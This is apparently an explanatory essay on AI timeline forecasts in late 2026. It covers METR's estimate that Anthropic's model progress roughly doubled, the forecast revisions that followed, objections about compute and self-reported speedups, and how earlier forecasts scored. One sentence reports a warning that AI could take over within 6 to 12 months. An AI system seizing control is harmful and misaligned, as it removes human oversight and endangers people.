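Until late 2026, forecasters had to infer this speedup from surveys and trials. METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

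Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error in the baseline. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR concluded that anything from 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising.

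According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR took no payment for the work and could publish its main conclusions freely, so the assessment is much better evidence than a company's own survey.

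The threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress in Anthropic's safety policy is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

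### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4%.

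All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, had been January 2030, so his forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher must have moved at least two years earlier in three months. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028.

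They reached the 2027 date by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep runs of the AI Futures Model that have a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
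| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from one company over about a year, and some rely on what its staff report. The earliest date also depends on treating the 1.7 as known. If Anthropic's total speedup were 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, the same arithmetic would put the speedup from AI at only about 1.2. Requiring the model to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 as well moved its dates later, because growth between May and November was then slower than in most of the runs previously kept.

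Other people also revised their views. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although in 2025 he gave only even odds that AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people by 2032. Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz gives a little under 50% odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and thinks many people are reacting to progress they should have taken into account months earlier.

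### Compute, self-reports and the last step

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argues that these revisions went too far. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

His main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in research compute, the computing power used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips as they become more productive. Using Greenblatt's full model, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual amount of research compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30% of a doubling, which alone exceeds the 20% METR left for everything except AI. In his later article, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half once research compute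 grows in step with AI's help.

This argument rests on incentives, because Anthropic has not published how much compute its experiments use. On this account, AI still contributed to the acceleration, since the company bought the extra chips partly because AI had become useful. The need for extra chips matters for the forecast because a company can't keep doubling its research compute as easily as it can run more copies of a model, so an acceleration that needs both is more likely to slow down.

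Tadepalli also doubts the reported speedups. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff used emoji to report how much faster AI made their work, and the reported speedup reached twelvefold in October. METR gave these polls little weight, but Cotra and Tadepalli had both used them to show that AI could explain the whole acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he suspects that few of those researchers would agree.

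Asked a similar question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 in the researchers' work, but only 1.10 to 1.12 in overall progress. The comparison understates the total effect of AI because it leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave. But GPT-5.2 is a reasonable baseline for the change since the acceleration METR measured, because it came out in December 2025, close to when that acceleration began. METR's figure of 1.9 also applied to a different company, Anthropic.

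His remaining objection is about the step from an AI that automates AI research to one that matches top experts at everything. Many people with late forecasts accept that AI may soon do AI research but expect a delay afterwards, because a company will still need data from fields where nobody can quickly check the results. METR's assessment has no bearing on that question. Agents' poor results on messy work are a reason to take the objection seriously. The project's 35% to 65% for 2027 depends on the step being short.

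### How earlier forecasts have scored

Nobody can score these dates yet, but the target dates of many shorter-range forecasts have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of those forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
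| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
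| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took the leaders' predictions of six months to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

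Todd gave two reasons for his errors that bear on reasoning models. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also read benchmark scores too literally. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

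Forecasters also overestimated some progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%. In February, they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, they put it at 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

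A graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a central run of the model the graph was meant to represent.

Uplift was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the research speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Nine months later, the project interpreted METR's assessment as putting the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change may be real acceleration, but its size also suggests that nobody yet measures the speedup well. The project's dates now depend more on the speedup than on any other quantity.

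### What moved the dates

Time horizons and effective compute each measure the combined effect of reasoning, scaffolds and larger models, so the forecasts don't have separate inputs for the three. Todd finds that all four of the drivers he named in 2025 kept working, but his scores don't show how much each contributed.

Reasoning training probably affected forecasts most by shortening the doubling time. The 10.7 doublings to a one-year horizon would take 75 months at the old pace of seven months each, but 43 months at four months each. Reasoning training accounts for at most the 32-month difference, because base models were also improving, and by 2026 AI was probably helping to build them.

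Scaffolds had little visible effect on the dates based on time horizons. METR tests models in fairly simple loops and found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex. The AI Futures Project's reasons in April concerned new models and METR's new tasks, apart from a remark on Claude Code's sales. Scaffolds matter more in the August method because uplift and revenue depend on what people can do with a finished product, and engineers use models through products like Claude Code.

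Scaffolds are also necessary for the November argument, because a model can't run experiments without one. But suitable scaffolds existed before October 2025, and METR's estimate came mainly from the faster rise in model scores since then. The latest revision is therefore due more to stronger models than to any new way of running them.
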